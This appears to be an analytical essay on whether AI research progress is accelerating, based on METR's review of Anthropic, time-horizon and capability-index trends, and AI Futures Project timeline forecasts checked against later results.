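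*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index relative to Epoch AI's. The late-2025 break also appears in the public ECI, as nostalgebraist points out, so internal targeting can't be its only cause. Training toward public benchmarks could still contribute to the break in both indices. Anthropic could help narrow down the cause by publishing separate slopes for its internal and external benchmarks.

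Pretraining loss would be a better check, because it measures how well a model predicts text before any RL, so practice on coding tasks does not improve it. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. If the loss curve bent when AECI did, benchmark targeting would be a poor explanation for that part of the acceleration.

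A smooth loss curve would be much weaker evidence, because RL also adds real ability that the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on development on loss alone.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview was much better than the models around it, so it may have been a one-time jump that could be mistaken for a lasting change in the rate of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that it seems to belong to a new, larger tier of models. If extra computing power produced the gain, later models might return to a slower pace.

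dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways to see which interpretations fit the points. With a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay let the slope change ten weeks after Mythos became available inside the company, to allow time for researchers to make use of it, the factor was 1.69.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is defensible to read the public models alone as showing a jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the internal models rule out that reading. The table compares the estimates.

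| Fit | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with internal models | 1.9 |
| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, slope changes ten weeks later | 1.69 |

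dprkay's version and METR's agree closely about the present. In dprkay's plots, the Mythos models improve by 27 to 29 points a year, about the same as METR's recent trend. Dividing by 1.63 and 1.69 gives an earlier slope of roughly 17 points a year, against 15 in METR's. So most of the difference comes from how fast Anthropic was improving beforehand. Brinsa mentions that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is, and the policy's reference to the fastest sustained rate is meant for just this situation.

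A line through the Opus models alone is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. That trend can't continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay attributes it to Opus catching up by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. That would be another temporary boost to the recent slope. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently.

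dprkay also raises a more awkward possibility, that indices of this kind tend to produce straight lines whatever happens. Designers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can't do, and developers train their models in response to the benchmarks. Both habits would keep scores rising steadily, and might hide a real change of pace until it was large.

The newest data favour a lasting change. Kaplan's article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, the internal model is about twelve weeks ahead. A reader who replied to Lifland considered the internal model on trend. If Mythos had been a one-time gain, later models should by now have started to fall below the trend line.

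### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is below the threshold if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, but as Cotra describes the policy, it requires only that AI plausibly explains a doubling.

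METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes brought up hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, and which is labelled only as a factor other than AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration.

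The researchers did describe a believable way that AI could be speeding up their work. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI help. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Cotra tries to reconcile researchers working twelve times as fast with progress that is only twice as fast. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required labour speedup is the square of the algorithmic one. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates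 that labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the polls are rough and the model's equal weights are an assumption. The result is also very sensitive to the acceleration factor. With a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithmic progress needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour about 3 times. The estimated speedup of researchers from AI could therefore be a few times or close to ten times, depending on the choice between the Anthropic-only and all-developer estimates.

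METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers mentioned "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

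Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR reports that what it saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

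The redactions cover the evidence that could separate real acceleration from benchmark-specific gains. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, can show how much less computing power a model needs to reach a given level, which depends less on test design. Without this evidence, outsiders are left mostly with AECI, which can't distinguish the two. METR's private evidence is a good reason to trust its estimate more than AECI alone would justify, but METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

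The arrangement also had limits unrelated to trade secrets. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access in the future.

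## Forecasts checked against later results

Anthropic redacted most of what METR saw, so outsiders need another way to judge how far they can trust benchmark scores. One is to compare forecasts based on the scores with later results. The record is short because most of the forecasts date from 2025 and 2026, and it is hard to interpret because the later results are often benchmark scores too.

### Two routes from a score to a date

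The simpler route is to extend the time-horizon trend. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could take over some part of research, works out how many doublings away it is, and multiplies by the doubling time:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses an elaborate version of this method to predict when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. After METR's new suite and several strong models came out, Kokotajlo cut his estimate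 of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The formula shows how much each input matters. Suppose the best model's 80% horizon is one hour. A working year is then 11 doublings away, or 44 months at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's earlier inputs would give 69 months, mostly because of their longer doubling time. If practice on similar tasks has inflated the measured horizon to twice its real value, the real date is four months later than the forecast. If growing inflation makes a real doubling time of five months look like four, the real date is 11 months later.

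Saturation causes a different problem by making the forecast's starting point uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the forecast date is uncertain by more than a year even if everyone agrees on the trend. A few tasks can also shift the starting point. In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 (2025) pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time took people between one and four hours, and that the topics of those tasks were public.

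Forecasters who use the 80% horizon face an extra problem because METR's curve has only two parameters and can't fit high and low success rates separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR describes the figure as something of an afterthought. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Moss also found that four reasonable curves fitted METR's past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

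The AI 2027 forecasters' second method, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts by forecasting when AI will saturate RE-Bench. It then adds an estimated time for each thing RE-Bench leaves out, such as months-long projects, large codebases and work without a score to guide it.

If developers have trained toward RE-Bench-style problems, the benchmark saturates early and the forecaster starts timing the gaps too soon. That error stays the same size if the gap estimates are right, but it grows if the forecaster assumes from the fast rise on RE-Bench that the gaps will also close quickly, or uses an inflated horizon trend to estimate the step from eight-hour tasks to months-long ones. Once saturated, the benchmark provides no further evidence. Opus 4.6's 97% success rate arguably ended the first stage in February 2026, so the forecast has since depended on judgments about the gaps.

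The list may also be missing some gaps. One candidate is Naam's finding that agents do much worse on delegated work than on benchmarks. Another is having new ideas. For example, belief propagation, a method of reasoning about probabilities, needs so little computing power that a 1960s mainframe could have run it. Robert Gallager published a version in 1962 for decoding error-correcting codes, but Judea Pearl didn't propose it as a general method until 1982, and Radford Neal recognized in 1996 that the two were the same. Faster engineering would probably not have produced the general method sooner. But an AI that had read every paper might have linked the two, so this gap may not be long.

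### The AI Futures Project's dates

By August, the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and small differences in that assumption lead to very different forecast dates.

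They added two methods that don't depend on benchmarks. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was already 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

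This method also has a weakness, because the growth rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The speed-up they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR experiment had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the true starting speed-up was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029.

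All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two benchmark-based measures would be, because revenue and staff surveys have different flaws from test scores. The forecasters' overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Halstead's in January 2029. Lifland's 90th percentile was in 2070.

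Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company has one when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The table gives the dates from their various methods.

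| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's records of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
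| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks because several rows depend on METR's estimate, the largest single reason for the change, or on the same company's internal figures. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff reports may be too optimistic and that their own explanation of why their earlier model failed is highly preliminary. Forecasters who rely on public models also miss the steeper trend, which appears only when unreleased models are included, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

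### What the forecasters got wrong

In January 2026, the best measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. That month, Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

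By 5 March, Cotra's forecast already looked too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if time horizons could still be measured by then.

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about a working week. The table extends that estimate to the end of December using METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months, and compares it with simple extrapolations of Opus 4.5's horizon from its release in late November 2025.

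| Forecast or projection | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 extended, doubling every 7 months | 18 hours |
| Cotra in January (median) | 24 hours |
| Opus 4.5 extended, doubling every 4 months | 48 hours |
| METR's November result carried forward | 52 hours |
| Opus 4.5 extended, doubling every 3.5 months | 67 hours |
| Cotra in March | More than 100 hours |

Cotra's January forecast was too low by about one doubling, and the March correction was too high by about the same amount. The comparison is rough because the suite changed, but extending the trend since 2024 would have given the closest forecast. The March overshoot may partly reflect noise in one model's score. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of the faster trend, noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the existing line even though its 50% horizon was well above it.

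Extending the older trend has produced poor forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a version of METR's original 2025 paper, predicted a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach one working month in about July 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

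Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, possibly reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027* also ran ahead of actual progress at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. By August, the project estimated actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

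For 2026, Greenblatt erred in the other direction. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR estimated about 2 times. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, and noted that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

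### Did discounting the benchmarks make forecasts worse?

Forecasts of time horizons were too low when forecasters gave weight to the slower long-run trend or expected the recent faster one to fade, and discounting the faster trend probably caused the error. In 2025, Greenblatt took the horizon data largely at face value, estimating that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically. The Greenblatt forecast that failed in 2026 was about how much AI would speed up research, which benchmarks don't measure directly.

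Whether the forecast failed depends on which acceleration figure is used. If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is right and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

A later benchmark score can't settle the question either, because sceptics who discount the trend doubt that it reflects real research ability. METR's November result is another score on tasks that a program can mostly check. If benchmark-specific skill was tripling time horizons every year in 2025 and continued to in 2026, a forecaster who trusted the trend would predict the next score well and still be wrong about research ability.

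Records of real work are a fairer test, although they have their own problems. According to OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon for delegated work doubled about every five months, which is slower than the recent benchmark trend but faster than the long-run one. This suggests that it was right to discount the recent trend somewhat, but that using the long-run trend discounted it too much.

Horizon-based warnings may also come too late. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of about six months would be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research. METR found an acceleration of about that size when the best measured horizon was about a week, some 25 times shorter. The AI Futures Project saw the same mismatch. Actual benchmark results lagged its scenario in August, but by November it judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario.

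Inflated scores would normally produce the opposite error, with the horizon reaching its threshold before research speeds up. Either METR's acceleration estimate is too high, or research doesn't need horizons as long as forecasters assumed. Cotra gives an argument for the second possibility. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a month-long project can be divided fairly well. Agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any length, with some of them acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. If it works even moderately well, a threshold of a year is much too high.

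### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than two. Cotra's estimate of 4 to 9 times rests on two points: researchers improve only the algorithms, and they need compute for experiments as well as labour. Written as a formula, the same argument can be applied to the other estimates of acceleration. With F as the overall acceleration and s as the share of past progress that came from algorithms, algorithms have to improve 1 + (F − 1)/s times as fast. If labour and compute count equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that:

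labour speed-up = (1 + (F − 1)/s)²

Cotra's figures imply a value of s between one half and two thirds. The table applies the formula to the competing estimates.

| Overall acceleration | Where the figure comes from | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Low end of Greenblatt's forecast | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 1.3 | High end of Greenblatt's forecast | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 2.6 to 3.2 |
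| 1.7 | METR's estimate of AI's part at Anthropic | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2.0 | A full doubling | 6.3 to 9 |

Greenblatt's forecast was at least consistent. Lifland and colleagues mention his private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, which the formula converts to an overall acceleration of about 1.15 to 1.2. The disagreement with METR is therefore about how much AI helps researchers, and it is much wider than it appears from the figures 1.3 and 1.7.

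The table covers only the start of an acceleration. As the easy improvements run out, AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace, which is how Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold today. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would not be equivalent, since ten people don't do ten times the useful work of one. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

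The required labour speed-up depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute count equally. An overall factor of 1.7 would need a labour speed-up of only about 3 to 4 if labour accounted for two thirds of the result, but 9 to 14 if it accounted for one third.

### Statistical checks on the trend

Other researchers have tested whether the time-horizon trend holds under a different analysis of the same data. Fithian and Drew Nguyen replaced METR's straight-line assumption about difficulty with a flexible curve. They fitted the new version to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. It was more accurate than the standard method on all 12 of their measures, though many of the differences were small.

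Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. For the strongest models, the old and new estimates nearly coincide. The correction therefore changes the chart mainly around GPT-4, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these ability estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, which suggests that METR's chart may track general ability on its tasks more closely than literal task length.

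Two of their findings should worry forecasters more. When an AI tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeated runs therefore add little information, and narrowing the estimates requires more tasks. They also see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty again rose little with length, say between a week and a month, horizons would leap with little gain in ability and cause a false alarm. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons would stall while ability kept improving.

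METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. The November re-analysis by ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

For a nearby threshold, the possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons matters more than the possible 10% error in the doubling time. At METR's latest rate, the horizon takes 7.4 months to grow from 40 hours to a working month. The horizon error shifts that date by more than four months, and the doubling-time error shifts it by three weeks. For a threshold 11 doublings away, the two errors shift the date by about the same amount. Neither analysis can detect training on benchmark-like tasks, because both start from the models' recorded successes and failures.

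### Whether the indicators confirm one another

People often defend the trend by noting that other measures sped up at the same time. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's history and checked which best predicted the next six months. The first three measures had clearly accelerated, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models fitted them best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

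Lewis doubts that the three agreeing measures are independent, because their scales may all have changed at the same time, when models moved on to tasks and benchmarks that separate them more sharply. Long tasks separate models more sharply because each is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed, so small gains in reliability compound. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the chain 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. The mathematics index may have changed in a similar way. Only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that one separates models 30% to 40% less sharply than the rest.

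WeirdML's steady trend fits both Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's explanation about training formats. Even if Lewis is wrong, the three accelerating measures are not fully independent, since they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers target. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's critique of the METR graph, objects to comparisons across other fields because many of the human times are guesses and developers also tune their models for those benchmarks.

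The ECI and the time horizon shouldn't count as two separate confirmations of the 2024 acceleration. Together they are probably somewhat stronger evidence than either alone, because their tasks only partly overlap. A useful test would be a benchmark that separates models weakly, covers a subject developers train on, and has results from before and after 2024. If its scores also began rising faster in 2024, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker, though training toward the benchmark could still explain the acceleration.
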